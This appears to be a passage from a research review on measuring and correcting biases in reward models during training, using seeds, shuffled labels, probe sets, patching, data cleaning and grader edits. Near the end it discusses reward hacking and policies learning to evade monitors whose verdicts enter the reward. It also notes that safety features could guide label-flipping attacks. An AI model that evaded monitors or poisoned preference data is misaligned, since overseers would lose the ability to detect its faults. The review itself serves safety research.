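A random seed determines the order of the training pairs and the starting weights of the reward head, so two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce different reward models. To measure how much they differ, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of T5, a language model from Google, at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each copy with five further seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

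On two preference tasks, reward models' accuracy on familiar data varied little, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points. But when reward models from different pretraining runs picked the best of 16 sampled answers, two of them chose different answers more than half the time. Some disagreement is expected, because several of the 16 answers may be almost equally good. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often. Varying the fine-tuning seed is therefore enough to test a claim about reward models built on one particular language model, but it would understate the variation among reward models in general.

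Averages over a test set can hide differences between training runs. *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, reports two preference-training runs that differed only in their seed. One model got 35.0 percent of the four-event problems right and the other got 41.5 percent, but both got 14.5 percent of the six-event problems right. Each bias and each category of the probe set therefore needs its own estimate of variation.

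Estimates of the variation between seeds also can't be carried over from one training method to another. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), three seeds reproduced the same overall pattern, but the standard deviation between them ranged from 0.012 to 0.076 across models and training methods. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared two methods of preference training over three seeds each, and the standard deviation of the win rate was 0.48 points for one method and 1.40 for the other.

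None of these results concerns when a change happens. The closest evidence comes from *PolyPythias* (2025), which provides ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes. Capabilities mostly emerged at similar stages across runs, but a few runs differed substantially. Christian and colleagues fixed their seeds so that others could reproduce the runs, and don't report repeats with other seeds. Their 54 prompts show how much the results depend on wording, but not how much they would vary if training were repeated.

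Five runs give a much more precise average than three. If s is the standard deviation between runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average extends about 2.5s to either side with three runs and about 1.2s with five.

### Runs with shuffled labels

Some changes would happen during training whatever the labels were. The hidden states shift, and the random starting weights of the reward head affect the scores. To measure these changes, researchers can swap the chosen and rejected answers in a randomly selected half of the pairs and train again with the same settings. A change that is just as large in these runs as in the original isn't evidence that the reward model learned from the labels.

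Shuffling the preference labels removes almost all of the link between length and preference. With 77,000 pairs, the longer answer would win 49.6 to 50.4 percent of the time in 95 percent of shuffles. If the length score reaches 0.08 in some shuffled runs, a score of 0.08 in an ordinary run is little evidence of a real change. The shuffled runs should last one epoch, because a grader trained on the same pairs again can begin to memorise the random labels.

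The same shuffled-label control would test whether preferences were inherited in the runs by Christian and colleagues. If the head learned from real labels to use differences that already existed between Llama and Gemma, the direction of the gap should be consistent across seeds in the ordinary runs but vary from seed to seed when the labels are shuffled.

Changing only some of the labels can also be informative. *Learning Where It Matters* flipped labels at five rates, either at random or depending on answer length, before training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on preferences. With one training method, accuracy fell from 66.2 to 58.8 percent as the rate of random flips increased. If a reward model's length bias comes from the labels, length-dependent flips should change it much more than the same number of random flips.

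### Probe sets and thousands of features

Probe sets have to stay out of training because reward models memorise individual pairs, and a model's score on a memorised pair reflects memorisation rather than a general preference. Holding out whole prompts is safest, since two pairs with the same prompt may share an answer.

The set also has to be large enough. At an accuracy of 70 percent, the 95 percent interval is about ±6.4 points with 200 pairs, ±2.8 with 1,000 and ±2.0 with 2,000. Comparisons between checkpoints can be more precise, because the grader scores the same pairs each time. If 80 of 1,000 pairs change from wrong to right and 40 change from right to wrong, accuracy has risen by 4 points, with an interval of about ±2.1. Treating the two sets of results as if they came from different pairs would widen the interval to about ±4.0, and the rise would be hard to distinguish from noise.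 Nadaf describes the library's small probe sets as "diagnostic, not statistical" and recommends that users supply their own.

Testing many features creates false discoveries even with a large probe set. Du and colleagues used a dictionary of 12,288 features. If none of them had changed, testing each at the usual 5 percent level would still flag about 614 as changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a feature would need a p-value below about 0.000004. A threshold this strict would miss many real changes.

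Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ 0.05 × k / 12,288

and accepts the first k features. If 100 features had p-values below 0.0004, all 100 would pass, and about five of them would probably be false. Christian and colleagues used both corrections in their comparisons of word lists. The number of tests has to include every checkpoint and layer that the researcher searched, not just those in the final chart. Another safeguard is to select features on half of the prompts and test them on the other half.

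### Retraining from a checkpoint

Suppose a feature for long explanations and a preference for long answers appear during the same interval of training. The feature may have caused the preference, or both may have come from the same training pairs. Removing the feature from the finished reward model only tests whether the model uses it now. As Barez and colleagues point out, that test doesn't establish that the feature's formation caused the behaviour to develop.

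A more direct test is the forked run, in which researchers start two or more continuations from one checkpoint, change a single factor and compare the resulting models. To test whether certain pairs caused a length bias, one continuation could leave out enough pairs whose chosen answer is longer to balance the data. The other should leave out the same number of randomly selected pairs, so that both train for equally long. Both also need the optimiser's saved state and the same learning rates as the original run, since a restart can itself change the result.

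Forking training at several checkpoints can show when a bias forms. If balancing the data from step 100 onwards prevents the bias but balancing it from step 1,000 doesn't, the pairs between those steps were enough to establish the bias. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which poor data early in training caused permanent deficits, while the same data later did not.

But removing data can have side effects. In one study, deleting some personal information from a language model's training data made the model memorise more of the personal information that remained. Deleting pairs in which a longer answer won could remove most of the detailed explanations from the chosen answers. The test is worth repeating with altered pairs, for example by shortening the chosen answers while keeping their content.

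### Patching between checkpoints

Swapping activations between two checkpoints on the same text takes less compute because it needs no retraining. According to *Weight Patching* (2026), such swaps show where changed information takes effect when the model runs. They don't identify the parameters or training pairs responsible for the change.

When activations are transferred between checkpoints, the main risk is that the receiving network can't use them. Hidden states may have rotated or grown during training, so the transfer could cause damage unrelated to the preference under study. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for this by transferring activations for a different arithmetic problem and measuring the effect relative to transferring activations for the same problem. In a reward model, the equivalent would be to give the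 later checkpoint the earlier one's activations for the chosen answer while it scores the rejected one. The control would use the earlier checkpoint's activations for the rejected answer. The difference between the two results is the effect of the answer's content, without the damage from crossing checkpoints. The arithmetic experiment used only 15 problem pairs and did not isolate a simple mechanism.

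Patching, which replaces some of one model's activations with another's, can miss a real change, so a failed patch is weak evidence that nothing changed. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), patching activations from a fine-tuned model into a base model within one chosen plane raised accuracy only from 36.3 to 37.3 percent. Patching them along a few directions in which the two models differed raised it to 73.0 percent. Researchers should therefore patch a whole layer before they look for a smaller part that accounts for the change.

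*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) swaps layers between the old and new graders to test whether a change in the late layers depends on a change in the early ones. Suppose a pair has a margin of 0.2 in the old grader and 1.0 in the new one. Old early layers with new late layers give 0.3, and new early layers with old late layers give 0.6. The new late layers therefore add 0.1 to the margin when the early layers are old and 0.4 when they are new. Three quarters of that 0.4 depends on changes in the early layers, so it would be misleading to attribute all of it to the late layers.

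Patching activations from one checkpoint into another supports a causal claim when the control swap does little damage, the new activations lie within the receiving network's normal range, and both runs use the same tokens in the same positions. The metric and the type of patch must also stay the same, since *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* found that changing either can change the conclusions. If hidden states have grown, the patches must also be equal in size. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) used equal-sized perturbations as one of its controls on language models.

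### A protocol for one 3B reward model

The following plan would test when a grader built on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct acquires biases towards length, formatting and agreement with the user. It uses the same Skywork pairs, low-rank adaptation, learning rate and batch size of 16 as the runs by Christian and colleagues, so that the results are comparable with theirs.

The test would train five reward models with different seeds on the real labels and five on shuffled labels. Each would train on 75,000 pairs for one epoch, or about 4,700 steps, with a constant learning rate after a 20-step warm-up. The test would hold out another 2,000 pairs with prompts that don't occur in the training pairs.

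**Checkpoints.** Each run would have 16 checkpoints, saved at steps 0, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640, then every 600 steps from 1,200 to 4,200, and at the end. Low-rank adaptation keeps them small, because only the added matrices, the head and the optimiser's state need saving.

The probe set can combine the 2,000 held-out pairs, used to measure accuracy and the average size of the margin, with 1,000 prompts for each bias. Each of these prompts has two answers with the same content that differ only in the property being tested. If the margins on these pairs vary about as much as ordinary margins, each bias score will have an interval of about ±0.06. Scoring everything takes 10,000 passes per checkpoint, less than a tenth of one exhaustive token search.

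At every checkpoint, the experimenter records the margins, the three bias scores, the norm and direction of w, and the final hidden states of all probe answers. These are enough to calculate the head and representation parts of every change. The experimenter also computes the contributions of the attention and MLP sublayers on the same pairs. Exact patching is slow, so the experimenter uses it only at the two checkpoints on either side of an onset, with answers of equal token length.

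A bias that passes the first test in the table below is then tested with forks. In each of the five ordinary runs, two continuations start from the last checkpoint before the bias appears. One trains on data from which pairs have been removed to balance the property between chosen and rejected answers. The other trains on data with the same number of pairs removed at random. If the longer answer is chosen in 58 percent of the pairs, balancing length means removing 16 percent of them.

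The main onset threshold is a bias score of 0.2, and the researchers repeat the analysis at 0.1 and 0.3. They write down these rules before training:

| Claim | What the results must show |
|---|---|
| The grader learned the bias from the labels | At the end, the scores of all five ordinary runs lie above those of all five shuffled runs, or all lie below |
| The bias began in a certain interval | At least four of the five ordinary runs cross 0.2 in that interval or a neighbouring one, and stay past it for two more checkpoints |
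| One bias came before another | The order is the same in at least four runs and at all three thresholds |
| The change came mainly from the head, or from the representation | The same part is the largest in all five runs, and large parts don't cancel |
| The suspected pairs caused the bias | The balanced continuation ends with a weaker bias than its control in all five runs |

If the labels had no effect, the first result would occur by chance about once in 126 experiments for any one bias, and at most 2.4 percent of the time for at least one of three biases. Testing for a bias only at the last checkpoint avoids running 16 times as many tests. The result for the forks would occur by chance once in 32 experiments. This is weaker evidence, so a second set of forks with altered pairs would be worthwhile.

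Researchers who can do only one training run could still follow the checkpoint schedule and measure the same quantities. They could report an interval for that run, but they couldn't claim that the bias normally begins within it.

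## Can measurements during training prevent or correct a faulty grader?

The protocol for the 3B reward model would reveal when a bias arose, but only after the run had ended. Nadaf proposes running similar checks while a reward model is still training, so that developers can stop or change the run before a fault becomes established. Developers can also clean the preference data before training or edit the finished reward model afterward. Both approaches have more experimental support so far than checks during training.

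### A proposed alarm

Nadaf proposes that the training program score a fixed set of diagnostic pairs every N steps. It would warn the developers if a bias changes sign, for example if a grader that used to penalise flattery starts to reward it. It would also warn them if some quality, such as honesty, is largely unmeasured. The library already contains the measurements, but Nadaf hasn't connected them to any training software and calls that step "a research programme, not a feature".

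The library's default probe set is too small to use as an alarm. It has three pairs for length, two each for confidence, formatting and sycophancy, and one for repetition. On the Skywork grader, these probes gave large values of Cohen's d, −1.13 for length and −5.82 for sycophancy, but only one of the eight finite values that Nadaf reports for Skywork and ArmoRM is significant at the 5 percent level in an ordinary t-test. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per bias. In the protocol for the 3B model, 1,000 pairs gave each bias score an interval of about ±0.06. With the same spread, 30 pairs would give about ±0.35 and three pairs about ±1.1, which is larger than an ordinary margin. Scoring the same pairs each time reduces the noise, but three pairs may still not be typical.

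Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each test has a false alarm rate of 5 percent, testing three biases at 16 checkpoints gives an average of 2.4 false alarms per run. A change of sign is a particularly poor trigger because noise alone can flip the sign of a bias that is close to zero. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more cautious rule for policies. Its baseline monitors examine 16 evenly spaced training steps and date the start of reward hacking to the earliest suspicious step that later steps support. The same rule would reduce false alarms about graders but delay the warning.

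A full scan for biases reportedly takes about five minutes, so scanning every 50 steps of a 4,700-step run would take almost eight hours. This doesn't support Nadaf's claim that the checks take little time compared with a training step. However, an efficient program could finish a scan in less time than one training step, because the ten default pairs contain only 20 answers, while a training batch of 16 pairs contains 32.

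No published version of the alarm appears to exist. The training-time monitors in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, track the policy's training, when the grader is usually already finished. One of them tests the evaluator by making controlled changes to the policy's outputs. *DynaCF* comes closer because it tests the grader while the grader is being trained, but it uses the results to reweight pairs and doesn't issue warnings.

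### The distortion index

Nadaf's measure of unmeasured qualities is the distortion index, which builds on a theoretical paper by Wang and Huang. They argue that a policy will exploit whichever qualities the evaluation covers poorly. Each probe is a pair of answers that differ in some quality, and m is the grader's margin on that pair. The index rescales the margins to lie between 0 and 1, combines the probes for each quality and compares the result with the best-covered quality:

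c = (m − smallest m) / (largest m − smallest m)

coverage = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃)…

distortion = 1 − coverage / (highest coverage of any quality)

Suppose helpfulness, accuracy and honesty have one probe each, with margins of 4, 2 and 1. If the smallest and largest margins are taken across all three probes, the distortions are 0, 0.67 and 1. Honesty gets the worst possible value even though the grader scores the honest answer one point higher. If only the helpfulness margin then changes, growing to 8, the distortion for accuracy rises to 0.86. This would trigger an alarm set at 0.8 even though nothing about accuracy had changed.

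The index would stay the same if all three margins shrank to a tenth of their size. A quality without probes has a distortion of 1 at every checkpoint, whatever the grader has learned. The index therefore depends more on the choice of probes than on changes in the grader. For tracking, a separate score for each quality, calculated like the bias scores in the 3B protocol, would be easier to interpret.

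### Cleaning the preference data

*SAFER* uses features from a sparse autoencoder to find preference pairs that matter for safety. The researchers trained graders from Llama-3.2-1B and 3B on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then fitted an autoencoder with 16,384 features to the hidden states three quarters of the way up each network. For each feature, they compared its total activation on the chosen answers, A_c, with its total on the rejected answers, A_r:

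feature score = (A_c − A_r) / (A_c + A_r + C)

The constant C keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the top-ranked features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 features with the highest rating. For each answer, they then measured how strongly the safe features appeared per token relative to the unsafe ones. They scored every pair by how much higher this measure was for the chosen answer than for the rejected one.

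To test the scores, they flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs or removed the lowest-scoring pairs, and trained new graders on the altered data. The table gives the 3B grader's accuracy on two parts of RewardBench. Trained on the original data, it scored 94.86 on safety and 89.11 on chat.

| Basis for choosing pairs | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped | Safety, 4% removed | Chat, 4% removed |
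|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.92 | 84.64 | 94.32 | 92.74 |
| Grader's margins | 81.08 | 54.47 | 94.46 | 91.90 |
| Safety features | 75.14 | 90.50 | 96.46 | 90.86 |

Flipping 0.5 percent of the labels, or about 510 pairs, lowered the 3B grader's safety score to 86.89. The features identify pairs that affect safety, so an attacker could also use them to find such pairs.

The benefit of cleaning is smaller and less certain. Removing 4 percent of the pairs raised the safety score by 1.6 points. With 8 percent removed, the score is 95.95 in one of the paper's tables and 94.83 in another, for what appears to be the same grader. The autoencoder may also be unnecessary. Neither comparison method judges safety directly, so the comparisons don't rule out that GPT-4o could have found the same pairs by reading them.

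*SAFER* changes the data before training, but it requires a grader already trained on those data. Running it on an early checkpoint could make a full first run unnecessary, if the safety features have formed by then. The autoencoder may also need careful fitting. With one trained only on general text, removing 4 percent of the pairs lowered the 1B grader's safety score from 92.30 to 90.27.

### Changing the training

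Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, proposes a way to correct weak parts of a grader as it trains. Liu hypothesises that some groups of neurons, called circuits, specialise in rare kinds of preference. These circuits would be trained on few examples, so their scores would be unreliable and a policy could exploit them.

Liu would look for neurons whose average activation differs most between rare and common inputs, group those that activate together and confirm their effect by patching. Each circuit then gets a vulnerability rating. The rating depends on how consistently the circuit responds to similar inputs, how much small disturbances to it change the score, and how many of the rare inputs activate it. Training would add examples that activate the most vulnerable circuits, give rare cases more weight over time, and include the penalty

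λ × (variance of the circuit's activation across rare inputs)

Liu's paper is a position paper and reports no experiments. The penalty might do harm, because a circuit that distinguishes safe from dangerous drug doses in rare medical questions has to respond differently to them, while the penalty pushes it towards the same response every time. Other terms in the loss require a target score for each answer, which preference pairs don't provide. Liu acknowledges that circuits may overlap or change, and that finding them takes a lot of computation. NormBT, which also uses a measurement of the current grader, has been tested in experiments, but it corrects for distance between hidden states rather than for any particular bias.

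### Choosing when to stop

Stopping training early is much simpler. The *SAFER* graders trained for two epochs, with a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the researchers kept the checkpoint that performed best on validation data. There is some evidence that long training hurts. Verhoeven and colleagues' graders lost two or three points on unseen pairs after the first epoch, and *Nemotron-Cascade* reports its best results from a single epoch.

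A more biased checkpoint can have higher validation accuracy. Suppose the chosen answer is longer in 58 percent of the validation pairs. An early checkpoint ranks 80 percent of those pairs and 60 percent of the others correctly, for an overall accuracy of 71.6 percent. A later checkpoint ranks 90 and 48 percent correctly, so it does worse than chance when the better answer is shorter, but its overall accuracy is higher, at 72.4 percent. With 2,000 pairs, this 0.8-point difference is well within the margin of error, so the developers could choose the less biased checkpoint without any measurable loss of accuracy.

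The best time to stop training also depends on the fault. In the runs by Christian and colleagues, the gap between Llama and Gemma graders narrowed during the first third of training, so stopping very early would have left more of the starting model's bias in the grader. Reliance on memorised artefacts should grow later, especially when pairs repeat. Tracking several biases across checkpoints would show whether any checkpoint avoids both problems.

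### Editing the finished grader

*One Bias After Another* also describes a correction that needs no retraining. The researchers derived a direction p for length in the same way as Nadaf's verbosity direction, using padded and concise correct answers. The correction removes the part of each hidden state h that lies along p:

h → h − (p · h)p

The score then changes by −(p · h)(w · p). Replacing the reward head's weights w with w − (w · p)p changes the score by the same amount, so the method is equivalent to the edit of the reward head that Nadaf suggests as future work.

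The table shows the results from *One Bias After Another* before and after the correction. The accuracy columns show how often each grader scored a correct answer to a mathematics problem higher than an incorrect one. The last column gives the rank correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2.

| Grader | Accuracy, concise answers | Accuracy, padded answers | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
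| OpenAssistant | 49.5 / 45.8 | 83.7 / 46.6 | 0.611 / 0.067 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 / 78.9 | 67.5 / 75.9 | 0.465 / 0.496 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 / 84.5 | 71.0 / 81.4 | 0.296 / 0.305 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 / 75.3 | 67.7 / 69.8 | 0.267 / 0.305 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 / 81.9 | 56.2 / 75.5 | 0.369 / 0.441 |

On the mathematics problems, the correction narrowed the gap between accuracy on padded answers and accuracy on concise ones in all five graders. On RewardBench 2, it almost eliminated the OpenAssistant grader's correlation with length, significantly increased the AllenAI grader's, and did not significantly change the other three. The same edit can have opposite effects because the newer graders had penalised padding in mathematics, and removing that penalty raised the scores of long answers everywhere. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much of the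 correlation on RewardBench 2 is due to longer answers having better content.

The researchers also had each grader pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt, which is closer to how developers use scores. On mathematics problems, the correction raised the average accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from the OpenAssistant grader, which improved from 32.8 to 36.4 percent, while the others changed by at most 0.2 points. For general instructions, the researchers built new length directions and compared the corrected graders' selections with those of the uncorrected graders. The corrected graders' selections had a length-controlled win rate above 50 percent for four graders but 46.2 percent for the AllenAI grader.

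The same method worked for expressions of uncertainty. After the correction, hedging a correct answer barely changed accuracy on average. It did not work for sycophancy. On one set of questions, the correction reduced how often the 8B Qwen grader followed a user's wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16.0 percent, but it also reduced how often the grader benefited from correct ones from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. Agreement with correct users and agreement with mistaken users seem to share a direction, so the method can't remove one without the other.

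### When checkpoints add to an audit

Testing the finished grader would reveal most of the biases that an alarm during training could detect, and the probe-based correction needs only the finished grader. Earlier checkpoints are most useful for choosing when to stop training. They are less useful than they may seem for finding the data that caused a bias.

Knowing when a bias appeared usually doesn't identify the training pairs that caused it, because training programs normally shuffle the data. If a length bias appears between steps 160 and 320, with batches of 16, those steps cover 2,560 pairs. These are a random sample, and a different sample would probably have had much the same effect at that point. The timing helps identify particular pairs only if the order isn't random, for example if the developers train on one dataset after another. Otherwise, finding the cause requires scoring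 the pairs, as *SAFER* does, or retraining from a checkpoint without the suspected ones.

An alarm could also save computation, but usually not much. A test at the end of training already keeps developers from training a policy with a faulty grader, so stopping earlier saves only the rest of the grader's own run, which may be a few hundred steps. The savings would matter more for very large graders, or for developers who train dozens of graders to compare settings.

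### Using the monitor as a training target

A measurement can stop being informative once training optimises it. Suppose developers add a penalty on w · v, where v is a fixed direction for length. The grader can satisfy the penalty by representing length along another direction that still raises the reward. The measurement would then be zero, but long answers would still score higher. Penalising the margins on a set of probe pairs has a similar problem, since the grader could memorise those pairs.

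An alarm that only informs the developers is less vulnerable, because the preference loss doesn't reward the grader for hiding a bias from a test that isn't part of the loss. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy can gain by avoiding detection when a monitor's verdict is part of the reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studies that situation with monitors that read the policy's activations or judge its answers. It also includes simulated monitors with accuracies of 90, 70 and 50 percent, created by flipping correct labels at random. Comparing a real monitor with a simulated one of equal accuracy could help show whether the real one failed because of ordinary errors or because the policy adapted to it.

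Developers can still make an alarm less reliable by using it to choose between runs. If 20 graders are equally biased and each measured bias score has an interval of ±0.06, the lowest score will on average be about 0.06 below the true value. Developers can avoid this error by keeping a second probe set and using it only once, on the final grader. For hidden-state directions, they should also refit the probe after any correction.

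### Does a clean reading predict a good policy?

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no test on a fixed set of answers can guarantee that a correction will work. Even if a developer removes a bias completely on the test answers, reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards high-scoring answers that may be rare or absent in the test. Two graders can agree on every test answer and still score these answers differently, so even a tester who knew the true quality of every test answer couldn't tell which grader would produce the better policy. A probe set is also a fixed set of answers, so the same limit applies to an alarm based on one.

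A length penalty can change a policy in unexpected ways. In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using scores from a Skywork grader. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens and ran each setting with four seeds. The penalty made answers shorter, but the policy also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

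The researchers conclude that once length was penalized, the model raised its score by sounding more confident instead. A simpler explanation is that short answers leave less room for qualifications and reasoning. Asking the starting model to write equally short answers would help separate the two explanations. The penalty may also have been stronger than the grader's bias toward long answers, in which case the experiment shows the effect of overcorrecting.

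The proof also shows that testing on answers from the optimised policies, while tracking several biases, can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. The paper surveys 30 published correction methods, none of which was published with enough evidence to make this distinction. It recommends using at least two policies, with either best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

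Developers could also run this test during reward model training. They could save 16 answers to each of 500 prompts from each of two policies, score them with every checkpoint, and select each policy's highest-scoring answer to each prompt. That takes 16,000 forward passes per checkpoint, compared with 10,000 for the probe set in the 3B protocol. The selected answers would show what each checkpoint favours among answers that policies write, although reinforcement learning can move a policy further than best-of-16 selection does.

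Nadaf proposes a more direct test of whether measurements on a grader predict a policy's faults. The experimenter leaves one quality out of the evaluation, computes the distortion index, and trains a policy against the grader with the reinforcement learning algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO). If the index works, the quality it flags should deteriorate. But the index is always 1 for a quality without probes, so the experimenter's choice of which quality to leave out determines the prediction. If the training pairs still trained the grader to reward that quality, it might not deteriorate. A better version would remove different amounts of the relevant training pairs, keep probes for every quality, and check whether the index predicts the deterioration better than ordinary accuracy does.

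No published study appears to have run either version. The best-of-64 results and the length-penalty experiment both link a correction to the resulting answers, but neither uses measurements from the grader's own training. Researchers could do so with the checkpoints that Christian and colleagues released. They could train a separate copy of the same starting policy with each of the nine checkpoints from one run, after rescaling the checkpoints' scores to the same spread, and test whether each checkpoint's bias scores predict how the policy's answers change.
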